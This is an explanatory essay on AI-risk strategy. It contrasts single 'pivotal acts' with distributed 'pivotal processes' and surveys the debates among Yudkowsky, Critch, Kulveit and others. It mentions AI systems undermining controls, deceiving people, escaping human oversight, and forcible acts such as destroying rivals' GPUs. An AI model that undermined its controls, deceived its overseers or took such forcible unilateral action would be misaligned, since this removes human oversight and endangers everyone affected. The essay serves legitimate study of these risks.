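# Pivotal processes in planning for the transition to advanced AI

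## The problem and its basic terms

In planning for advanced artificial intelligence, a pivotal process is a set of actions by many independent people and institutions that together move humanity from a dangerous course of AI development to a much safer one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in June 2022, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He meant it as an alternative to an older idea, the pivotal act, in which one person, institution or AI system brings about the change alone. Both ideas come from researchers who think that advanced AI could kill most or all of humanity, and who ask what would have to change for that danger to pass.

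If several developers can build AI systems dangerous enough to cause a global catastrophe, a careful developer can still be harmed by a catastrophe that another developer's system causes, and so can everyone else. Similarly, someone who owns a house in a row of old timber houses with shared walls can rewire it, fit alarms and stop using candles, and still lose it to a fire that starts three doors down.

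### AGI, alignment and rogue AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers set the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts it at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. By that standard, the systems of late 2025 were still narrower than an educated adult, though far better than people at some tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has a stronger system in mind. He argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AGI will not stop at human ability, and cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. The scenarios behind the idea of a pivotal act mostly assume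 this stronger kind of system.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. In this debate, people sometimes ask for much less. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one superhuman engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which concerns threats to the United States, treats rogue AI as a new class of adversary. Defence planners are used to human opponents, whether states or not, but a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten.

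*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for cases in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. The term covers more than systems that break out. It also includes cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems, and cases where economic, cultural and governmental influence gradually shifts to AI without any single rogue system causing it. Researchers have seen current systems undermine controls in certain scenarios, which is evidence about some of the abilities involved but does not show that these systems could cause a full loss of control.

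### Why one careful developer is not enough

Suppose that ten projects can each build a dangerous system and that each has a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Together the ten carry a yearly risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one project becomes perfectly safe, the yearly risk falls to 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%, and the risk over ten years falls from about 63% to 60%. One project can therefore eliminate its own risk and still leave the world almost as exposed as before. A large improvement needs something that lowers the risk from all ten, including the ones whose managers do not care.

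There are already a fair number of developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists twelve companies that have published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and these are only some of the companies that promised one. Several of the twelve are not among the technical leaders. The twelve companies' commitments differ a good deal. In the versions the report lists, Meta committed to stop development at its highest risk level, while xAI tied its safeguards to scores on public tests. The report also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

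GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky therefore expects that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He doesn't derive these numbers, which are better read as an illustration of how the ability spreads to weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. In his view, if the strongest actors all hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

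*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reduces the number of actors needed to one individual, who releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. Its example is ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm. ChaosGPT caused none, so the claim is about what a later, more capable agent might do with the same instruction.

A careful developer cannot solve the problem by stopping, either. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) says that a developer who moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but one who moves too slowly may leave someone less cautious to cause it. In his analogy, a single mine is big enough to endanger every developer in the race. He expects the difficulty to remain even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. If a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, there could still be many developers, and some might not make the extra effort.

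Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went further in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that many of the people developing AI do not want to slow down at all, and that little would change if the safety-minded people withdrew. He had joined the AI developer Anthropic by then, so he has a stake in that conclusion.

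In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch agrees that if the first group to develop AGI makes it safe and other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But where others write that the first group "allows" the remaining projects to continue, he would write that the world allows them to. Much of the later disagreement follows from this change in wording, because it determines who is responsible for acting.

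### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or releasing dangerous AI. It ends when nobody can build or release such a system, or when such a system could no longer cause a catastrophe. Building a safe AGI does not by itself end the period.

An early account of the idea comes from MIRI (2017), a strategy update published with its December fundraiser. MIRI worked backwards from the future it wanted. A good long-run future, it argued, requires a stable period in which people have time to improve their judgment, solve alignment in full and work out what a good future would be. Somebody first has to end the acute risk period, because MIRI expected people making irreversible decisions under severe time pressure to make catastrophic mistakes. Ending that period requires some technology that reduces the risk. MIRI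 thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have early AGI systems, aligned and no more capable than necessary, carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.

The next link in the chain is a developer able to build those systems. MIRI said that anyone from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration might develop AGI first. In its main success scenario, however, one project ends the acute risk period. That project has a technical lead, strong security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions. It considered the chain the most plausible explanation of success, if success came, but thought less likely paths also deserved some resources.

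The update contains two separable ideas: a state of the world in which the acute risk period is over, and a guess about who will bring it about.

### Outcome, act and process

In the timber-house example, the residents want a street where a kitchen fire can no longer spread from one house to the next. One owner could achieve this alone through an act, such as buying the whole row and rebuilding it in brick, or bulldozing every second house without permission. It could also come about through a process in which each household puts in a brick party wall when it next renovates, the council lays a water main with hydrants, and the insurers refuse to cover open flames. No single measure in this process is enough, but together they stop fires from spreading and make the street about as safe as if one owner had rebuilt it.

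The definitions for AI follow the same pattern. A *pivotal outcome* is a state of the world that puts humanity on a much safer course, however people reached it. A *pivotal act* is a single action, by one person, institution or AI system, that is enough to produce a pivotal outcome. A *pivotal process* is a set of actions by many independent actors that together produce a pivotal outcome. Critch's full term is "pivotal distributed process".

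Critch's own example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear emitters is ready to send electromagnetic pulses that physically disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system, Critch would call that a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately took on parts of the work, such as designing the emitters, building them, and installing them in different jurisdictions, he would call it a pivotal process. He asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the system would make the world safe, but says it would need many more details and improvements to do so.

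An act differs from a process in the number of independent actors, not the number of people involved. A laboratory with a thousand employees working to one plan would still be performing an act, because Critch treats an institution as a single agent. The distinction is less clear when many states agree to hand the whole job to one international body, because creating the body looks like part of a process, while its later work looks like an act.

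### How the word "pivotal" changed

The word "pivotal" is older than Critch's distinction, and at first it did not imply a good outcome. Yudkowsky defined it in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that covered mathematics and AI alignment. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the entry to 2015. Under the original definition, an event was pivotal if it would make a large difference a billion years later, for better or worse, either by settling a win or a loss outright or by drastically changing the odds of one. Pivotal events therefore included an unaligned AI taking over the universe, the prevention of all hostile superintelligences, and an enhancement of human intelligence so strong that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive without it.

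This became awkward once people started using the word in arguments. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so the question "how hard is a pivotal act?" had two very different answers. Researchers nearly always meant the good kind and had no short name for it. In November 2021 an editor of the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, narrowed the definition to actions that will make a large *positive* difference a billion years later. Since then Arbital has used "existential catastrophe" for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" for both kinds together. The editor split the old list to match. The AI that takes over the universe was listed as a catastrophe, while intelligence enhancement and the prevention of hostile superintelligences became potential pivotal acts. The entry also warns readers not to stretch the term and gives a test for what counts as pivotal.

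The term reached a wider audience around the same time, when MIRI (2021) published a series of chat logs in which its researchers debated AI risk with people from other groups. Its summary of a September exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes pivotal acts as, in particular, actions that prevent any future AGI system from destroying the world. This is more concrete than a definition based on making a large difference in a billion years, and close to saying that a pivotal act ends the acute risk period. Discussion of the term picked up quickly after the logs came out. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people seem to have learned the term from context without reading the entry.

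Until June 2022, people who wanted to say that the world needed a large change for the better had to speak of a "pivotal act", which suggests someone who performs it. In April of that year, Critch published his criticism of AI developers who plan such acts. In June, Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to carry out a pivotal act. Later that month, on 17 June, Critch distinguished the outcome from the act and introduced the term "pivotal process". He still thought humanity should make a large change of course, but he objected to getting the whole change from a single agent.

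### What the distinction changes for planners

A planner who believes that only a pivotal act will suffice has to find, or become, the one actor who can perform it. That actor needs a lead over its rivals and an AI system that is powerful enough to affect every other project in the world and that it trusts enough to use. Yudkowsky illustrates the power required with an AI system that could burn all the world's GPUs. He says he does not advocate doing this, and calls it a mild overestimate of what the real task would take. Such a planner wants technical research on how to align a system that powerful.

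If a process could produce the same outcome, more people could help and more things would be useful to build. A company might secure its own network, or a government might pass a law within its own borders, and neither would need a machine capable of overpowering everybody else. The parts can also be completed one at a time. But the planner has to get many parties to do their share, which Critch admits is demanding, and check that their combined work would produce a pivotal outcome.

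The choice also affects who will feel threatened and therefore resist. A laboratory that intends to shut down all other AGI projects gives its competitors a reason to fear it and to hurry, which is central to Critch's objection to pivotal acts. Yudkowsky replied in a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the immune system was frightening too. He said that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what Critch thought would happen to countries that refused.

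## What makes a development pivotal

A planner who wants a pivotal outcome has to separate developments that would help bring it about from those that are merely useful. The usual starting point is the test in Arbital's entry on pivotal acts, which Yudkowsky wrote with single acts in mind. The test fits a process less well.

### The guarded definition

The definition requires an act to make a large positive difference "a billion years later", which nobody can check. The long horizon excludes effects that fade, so the main question is whether humanity survives and keeps a good future within reach. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives, but Arbital lists it as non-pivotal because it would leave the alignment problem just as unsolved. The same list includes making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

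Whether a development is pivotal also depends on how it makes a difference. A pivotal act settles a win, or makes one so much more likely that the best strategy changes. Arbital contrasts this with adding one more input to a large pool. Better mathematics may help alignment research, for example, but so many people and tools already contribute to mathematics that one more contribution rarely changes anyone's plans.

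Arbital calls this a guarded definition, meaning that its users deliberately keep it narrow because people will want to stretch it. Applying it still takes judgment. A very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and works unreliably on people who are already very smart, is not pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is also borderline, which is surprising because such a government might well be able to end the acute risk period.

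### The deck of cards

Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards, which a dealer turns over one at a time. Most of the cards represent ordinary AI systems, such as programs that play chess or trade shares. The aces represent superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person, with red for a good outcome and black for a catastrophe. The dealer continues until an ace or some other card ends the game.

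Suppose that only 10% of the aces still in the deck are red, and a card turns up that raises the share to 90%. That card is pivotal, even though the game continues and could still end badly. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Cards that make the dealer 1% slower, or that add or remove an ordinary card, are not pivotal either. A joker that permanently keeps all aces from appearing would change the game, but Arbital notes that it would not necessarily change it for the better.

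Pivotal developments remain possible even if companies build ordinary products such as voice assistants. This answers the common argument that companies will build voice assistants because consumers want those rather than general AI.

If a black ace kills everyone, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% saves about 80 million of the people now alive, in expectation. Even a one-point gain is therefore well worth pursuing, so "pivotal" has to mean more than "worth doing", as it does in Arbital's entry. The entry doesn't specify how large a gain, between one point and eighty, makes a card pivotal.

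### The oracle and the uploaded researchers

Arbital applies the test to an AI system that nobody trusts. Its operators isolate it so thoroughly that it can only produce proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs use Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, so a simple program can check them. The operators then throw each proof away and learn only that the theorem is provable, which leaves the system no way to smuggle out a message.

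This oracle might be safe, but nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world if we knew it was provable. Its defenders can say that it would advance mathematics, which matters to alignment, but that makes it only one of many contributions. The alignment problem would remain unsolved, and other developers could still build dangerous systems.

This verdict holds only as long as nobody has found a better use for a theorem prover. Yudkowsky would welcome one, according to remarks from his debate with Ngo quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*. He thinks a theorem prover might be much easier to build safely than an AI system that acts in the world, because it could perhaps reach superhuman results through vast memory and deep search without becoming an agent. If aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, he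 would see a plausible but uncertain way to reach safety.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to find a use that does not need aliens. It proposes using the system to earn $100 billion or more, funding an international organisation that watches for dangerous AGI research, and building support for a ban. The system might also break common forms of encryption and find unknown software flaws, which would help the organisation gather intelligence. A commenter objected that these were two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and the author agreed. The money could clearly come from elsewhere, and the proposal is least detailed on the hardest step, getting everyone to stop.

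Uploading researchers is a clearer example of a pivotal act. In this scenario, a limited AI system that can build molecular nanotechnology scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. This gives them about 27 years of working time per day, or about 190 per week. They might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the act as pivotal because the uploads would not exist without the AI system, so the system does more than add to existing efforts. The researchers also no longer have to race the rest of the world at equal speed, and they have almost unlimited time to check their work.

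### What the narrow definition is for

A funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity might offer grants for "AI safety". Some applicants will prefer to write papers they know they can finish, such as one on truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles or one on liability when a factory machine crushes a worker. An applicant can connect the truck drivers to human survival by arguing that unemployment slows economic growth, slower growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to prevent an AI arms race.

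Each step might be true, but the argument shows only that the effect on survival is not zero, which holds for almost any activity. Arbital describes this as a bait and switch, in which the applicant invokes the danger of extinction and then works on something with a doubtful effect on that danger. If a funder accepts "friendlier relations between countries" as a sufficient link to survival, it ends up paying for ordinary research that universities would have done anyway.

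Arbital gives a further reason to expect this drift. Important problems often stay neglected because something about them puts people off, such as the risk of working for years with nothing to show for it. Some of these problems may be impossible to solve, but Arbital argues that this would justify the paper on truck drivers only if no other neglected, solvable problem mattered more.

The definition also helps people who design limited AI systems. They want to find a task for which a specialized AI system would be much safer than a general one. This is easy if the task doesn't have to matter, since systems like Google Maps are already safe. Requiring the task to be pivotal rules out tasks that are safe but unimportant.

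Arbital acknowledges that this kind of sorting would be unnecessary if people could reliably estimate how much each intervention changes the odds. The definition is a rule of thumb for people who can't, and it errs on the side of excluding things.

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify, but only if it comes with a second plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if the second plan would secure a good outcome provided humanity survives those six years.

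### The objection to a threshold

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented under the same post that it would be better to drop the term than to guard it. In his view, it artificially separates pivotal actions from all others and encourages people to think up heroic ones. He gives the counterexample of a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure does not spread, rather than by making one strong intervention. Kulveit accepts that heroism sometimes works, and that armed police storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but he claims that most safety comes from other sources and that this will be true of AI too.

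Kulveit set out the wider disagreement in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). People who expect sudden jumps in AI tend to think in pairs of categories, such as weak and strong systems, or weak and pivotal acts. Once they treat one variable as a category, they start treating others the same way. For instance, if they define a "strong" system as one capable of a pivotal act, they soon conclude that research tools tested on weak systems will not work on strong ones. Kulveit expects steep but gradual change, with intermediate systems that developers can learn from, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but does it badly.

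He proposes looking for "steering forces" as an alternative to pivotal acts. These are forces, such as profit, culture or the usefulness of a technique, that move many developers in a safer direction. If aligned systems also perform better, developers will want alignment for commercial reasons. He thinks this incentive will probably grow as systems become more powerful, but he does not claim it will be enough.

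Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, answered that Kulveit's points were too general. If AGI were the one case in which gradual improvement fails, people could not learn this from a rule drawn from other complex systems. He also thought the lack of earlier pivotal acts proved little, since AGI is new in history. He argued that concrete plans look harder than vague ones because their steps make the difficulties visible. His reply relies heavily on his forecast that humanity will die unless some new technology stops AGI from spreading, so a reader who doubts the forecast has less reason to demand a single decisive event.

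A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* replied that even if AI capabilities improve smoothly, there is some point at which an AI system becomes able to kill everyone, and some point at which people with AI help become able to prevent it. If the first point comes before the second, gradual progress between them does not remove the problem.

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* insists on the threshold less than Bensinger does, and says that people who reject it should stop using the word "pivotal" instead of weakening it. Without some threshold, almost any helpful activity qualifies, and the word no longer helps anyone choose between plans. Many vague plans would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. Kulveit agrees that a planner should ask what safe end state a plan leads to, but still rejects the assumption that many small changes generally do not add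 up.

### When small measures add up

Whether small changes add up depends partly on arithmetic. To take invented figures, suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% per year. The chance of surviving 20 years is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Suppose also that each of several available measures cuts the remaining yearly risk by a fifth.

| Measures in place | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 20 years |
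|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 8% | 19% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 27% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 35% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 43% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 51% |

Each measure adds seven or eight percentage points, whichever one comes first. None looks pivotal on its own, so a funder who applied Arbital's test to one proposal at a time could reject all five. Together they raise the chance of survival from about one in eight to about one in two. That is a large change, but reaching Arbital's 90% would take fourteen such measures.

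The calculation supports Kulveit only under two assumptions. One is that the effects of the measures multiply. Suppose half of the yearly risk comes from engineered diseases and half from cyberattacks, and all five measures deal with cyberattacks. The yearly risk then falls only to about 6.6%, and the chance of surviving 20 years is about 25% rather than 51%. Real threats may come by more than two routes. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* listed nanotechnology, nuclear war, plagues, attacks on the power grid and information warfare, among others, and doubted that people would have a defence ready against each in time.

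The other assumption is that 20 years is the right period. If the yearly risk stays at 3.3%, the chance of surviving a century is below 4%. Under a constant risk, the five measures mostly delay a catastrophe, and they achieve almost nothing by Arbital's standard of a billion years. They matter in the long run only if the risk keeps falling, or if people use the extra years to end the acute risk period. A set of small measures therefore needs a second plan as much as one large delay does.

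Each part of a pivotal process is, by design, one input among many, so every part of even a successful process would fail Arbital's test on its own. A planner therefore has to apply the test to the whole set. But this allows the applicant with the paper on truck drivers to claim to be contributing to a process. The definition stays useful only if the applicant has to name the other parts, show that together they would produce a pivotal outcome, and estimate how much worse the result would be without the paper. The same requirement applies to work on securing infrastructure.

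### Time pressure inside the leading project

The uploaded researchers passed Arbital's test because they would have plenty of time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* questions whether they would use that time. The post sets aside whether any project should try to remove its rivals. It assumes that one project has removed them all and looks at what happens inside that project.

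The people in its main scenario keep improving a method for enhancing their own intelligence. As a precaution, they try each new version on only a quarter of the group. They then build a limited AI system that uploads them, keeps them sane and permanently removes every outside threat. It will also let them launch a far more powerful AI system to shape the future, once a majority votes for it. A majority can take away a member's vote. The group plans to spend a long time studying what goal the final system should have.

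Then the most recently enhanced members realise that the enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes. So these members have a reason to get the final system launched soon, with a goal that is already popular but that nobody has examined in depth. As the most capable members, they are probably also the most persuasive. They can truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous, since the next enhancement might change people's values again.

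Haste is dangerous here because the goal may have a hidden flaw. Being able to make an AI system pursue a goal does not guarantee that the group can tell a good goal from a bad one, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may be poor at predicting how the project will affect society. The post gives the example of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. One version of it turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and this flaw went unnoticed for years even though the proposal was well known.

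In a simpler scenario from the post, without enhancement or secrets, an ordinary population controls the limited AI system and can launch the final one with a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has that majority today, but a minority with different values grows every year, so the majority may decide to launch while it still has enough votes.

Both scenarios are invented, and the post acknowledges that every added detail makes a scenario less likely. They show that removing rivals does not guarantee time, but not how often the time would be lost. The risk does seem to come from a common motive, since people who expect to lose power have a reason to act while they still have it. MIRI's plan, in which a stable period for careful thought follows the acute risk period, therefore requires both the absence of competitors and some assurance for the people in charge that they will not lose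 their say by waiting.

One commenter on the post objected that an act is not pivotal unless it buys ample time. Another pointed out that Arbital requires only a drastic improvement in the odds, and counts the fifty uploads as pivotal even though they might also fail. On that reading, an act can be pivotal even if it leaves people short of time.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Arbital's deck analogy treats catastrophe as a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and finds it in much of the literature, including the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On this view, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the accumulative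 view, on which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and billions of household devices are poorly protected against attack. None of these problems threatens human survival on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy with their own crises to act together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

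In the decisive case, one system causes the harm, reaches almost everything and meets no effective resistance. In the accumulative case, many systems each damage some part of society. Damage in one part makes the others more fragile, and the trigger may be small.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of what it disrupted recovered. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative view less plausible than the decisive one, but says it still needs testing with computer simulations.

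If she is right, Arbital's example of the truck drivers looks less absurd, because unemployment that weakens economies and worsens relations between countries is close to one part of her 2040 scenario. The grant applicant would still have to show that this part accounts for much of the risk, but a long chain of causes would not by itself be a reason to dismiss a risk.

The two views also suggest different remedies. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole system. She would combine both approaches. However, whether a danger is sudden or gradual does not determine which kind of remedy it needs. Engineers prevent reactor meltdowns, which are sudden,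 with many separate layers of protection, and a single act could in principle remove a cause shared by many slow-building harms.

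## The single decisive act and the case against planning one

Yudkowsky set out his case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* and, less formally, in a discussion that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in September 2021. He assumes a decisive catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's sense, in which one unaligned AGI kills everyone. As numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to, and sooner or later one of them will build an unaligned one.
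2. An unaligned AGI of that kind kills everyone, so people cannot learn from the failure and try again.
3. Somebody therefore has to stop every other developer, which takes far more power than any developer has today.
4. Only an advanced AI system can supply that power, and a system that can supply it is too capable to be safe merely because it is weak.
5. So one of the first developers of AGI must align a powerful system well enough for it to carry out one decisive task.

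The system needs almost no knowledge outside that one task. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if humanity survives at all, he hopes it will be by using a superintelligence only to engineer molecular-scale machines. Ngo suggested using the AI to make faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

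He also gave Ngo a time limit for the decisive task. In the best case, he expects three months to two years in which very few actors have AGI and can choose not to push it to the point where it destroys the world, and the task has to be finished within that period. He does not derive these figures, but they matter because two years would give governments some time to react to what they see, while three months would give them almost none.

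### Why a weak system will not do

A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI system too weak to be dangerous could carry out, and that would still stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky says that nobody has found such an act because there isn't one. If the task were within human ability, people could do it now. They can't, because they face opponents of about the same ability who don't want them to succeed. The AI system therefore has to do things that its owners could not have worked out themselves, and a system capable of that can also do great harm.

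Yudkowsky adds that developers cannot get around this by training a system for the useful task alone. Driving a red car takes nearly the same skill as driving a blue one, and a system that can design molecular machines to destroy hardware has most of what it needs to design machines that kill people. The system also cannot learn the task through huge numbers of failed attempts, as systems usually do, because people would notice repeated attempts to destroy the world's AI hardware. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

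His example of a weak proposal is to improve public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be nice but would not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, but draws the opposite lesson. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he says that the danger of a single actor bringing about a pivotal outcome is most of his reason for not encouraging single actors to try.

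The argument is weakest where it moves from "people can't do this now" to "people need an AI system that can overpower the opposition". People may be unable to do something because they lack the means or because too few others agree to it. A commenter on Critch's earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which having more of one reduces the need for the other. At the extremes, someone who could align a godlike AI in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Realistic plans need some of both. The commenter added that a shock such as a pandemic may change politicians' priorities, though it will not make them wiser, and that this change helps people who have a plan ready.

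So a system much weaker than the one Yudkowsky describes might be enough if the opposition shrank first. Yudkowsky expects that it won't shrink in time. He may be right, but that is a forecast about politics, and the difficulty of aligning powerful systems isn't evidence for it.

Another commenter questioned the assumption, shared by Critch and Yudkowsky, that a safe first AGI would leave the world in danger as long as other projects continued. A leading project with a safe AGI could perhaps distribute vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attackers by threatening to shut down any AI that harms people, and help rivals reach compromises. It might also grow faster than the others and extend its lead. But the commenter conceded that safety takes time and money, so a careful project might lose its lead to careless ones.

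### "Burn all GPUs"

When Yudkowsky gave Ngo his example of burning all GPUs, he described molecular machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, melt every GPU and do nothing else.

He chose the example partly for political reasons. Every sufficiently powerful act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that mainstream politics takes seriously, so he talks about one he can honestly say he doesn't plan to carry out. He also thinks it would be a poor choice, because the machines would have to find GPUs in a very complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo that he had an easier task in mind, also outside the Overton window, but didn't say what it was.

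Readers therefore cannot judge the easier task, which is a problem for an argument that depends on such a task existing. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about Critch. In his comment on the June post, he wrote that he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these acts are, and that plans sound less frightening when people leave them vague.

Literally burning all GPUs might not be pivotal. One of Critch's readers asked what the developer would do the next day, when every government would regard it as an enemy, rebuild the chip factories and race harder than before. Another reader agreed that the act would have to include some way of preventing new GPUs, such as AI-written propaganda that changes governments' minds, or machines that nobody can eradicate. The first reader replied that a developer who could do this safely would in effect have become a world government, and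 that an AI system able to run a world government safely might be hardly easier to build than a fully aligned AGI. If so, the plan loses its main attraction, which is that aligning an AI for one limited task is supposed to be much easier than aligning it for everything.

A commenter who builds hardware and software systems raised a different objection, that physical work takes time. A superintelligence might design molecular machines in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to order parts, build new factories and find the faults. At the time, standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year because of a chip shortage. The commenter also pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. It destroyed perhaps 10% of the machines at a single target that its makers knew in detail, whereas a pivotal act has to reach every rival.

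Defenders replied that living things already copy themselves from simple, common ingredients, so molecular machines might not need factories. The commenter answered that somebody still has to make the first machine. If that takes a year, a project with a three-month lead cannot finish in time, even if its AGI is perfectly aligned.

### Harm before the act

Critch's April post begins with the consequences of planning a pivotal act. He asks the reader to imagine an institution that, in 2022, intends to use an AGI, its own or an ally's, to shut down all other AGI projects by force. His examples of force include hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to break their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get them closed by law, and threatening them. He argues that the plan is already doing damage, even though nobody has an AGI yet.

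The institution has to hire people who accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. These people will distrust neighbouring institutions and struggle to cooperate with them in good faith, and those institutions will stop wanting to work with or support them.

Relations inside the institution also suffer. As it grows, its members no longer know each other well, and people move between it and other employers. A new colleague who disagrees with the prevailing view may look like someone who will betray the plan. In his June post, Critch writes that, to the chief executive of a technology company, an employee who would break into other companies' property for the greater good looks like someone who might also walk out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the employer.

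If the institution nevertheless gets hold of a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Under that pressure, they may do something rash that makes a catastrophe more likely.

States have reasons to worry too, since carrying out a plan to destroy hardware everywhere would violate borders as well as property rights. One reader of the April post expected that as soon as a developer revealed that it had AGI, the nearest government would seize it.

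Critch presents most of this as prediction and gives no historical cases, but the mechanisms are ordinary. People avoid partners who may turn on them, and secrets leak when staff change jobs. He is less certain about how large the effects would be.

### The inference Critch rejects

Critch next examines an argument for such plans that he says he has heard from dozens of people. Its premises are that unaligned AGI could cause human extinction and that at least one of the other projects will probably build it if they continue. Its conclusion is that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy the other groups' hardware. Critch accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

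He objects that a company with an AGI doesn't have to use it to stop the others. Long before reaching AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who have no stake in the race. Some of them will not have believed such abilities were possible. Once they see the evidence, they can help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything alone, by force and at the last minute.

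He knew some readers would suspect him of attacking a position nobody holds. He replied that many people joke about melting the chip factories, and that at least a dozen he had met were serious. They told him AGI laboratories should shut down other AGI laboratories by force because nobody else would. He thought even the jokes could do harm by frightening people who didn't realise the speaker was exaggerating.

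A commenter under the post replied that these people disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about persuading anyone, not because they have made a logical mistake. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and argued that telling these people that stopping dangerous projects is a job for the United Nations does not help if they cannot get the United Nations to care.

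This seems right about the logic. The argument is missing the premise that nobody else can be brought to act in time, which most of its supporters would gladly add. The conclusion then follows much more closely, and Critch disagrees with them about whether the premise is true.

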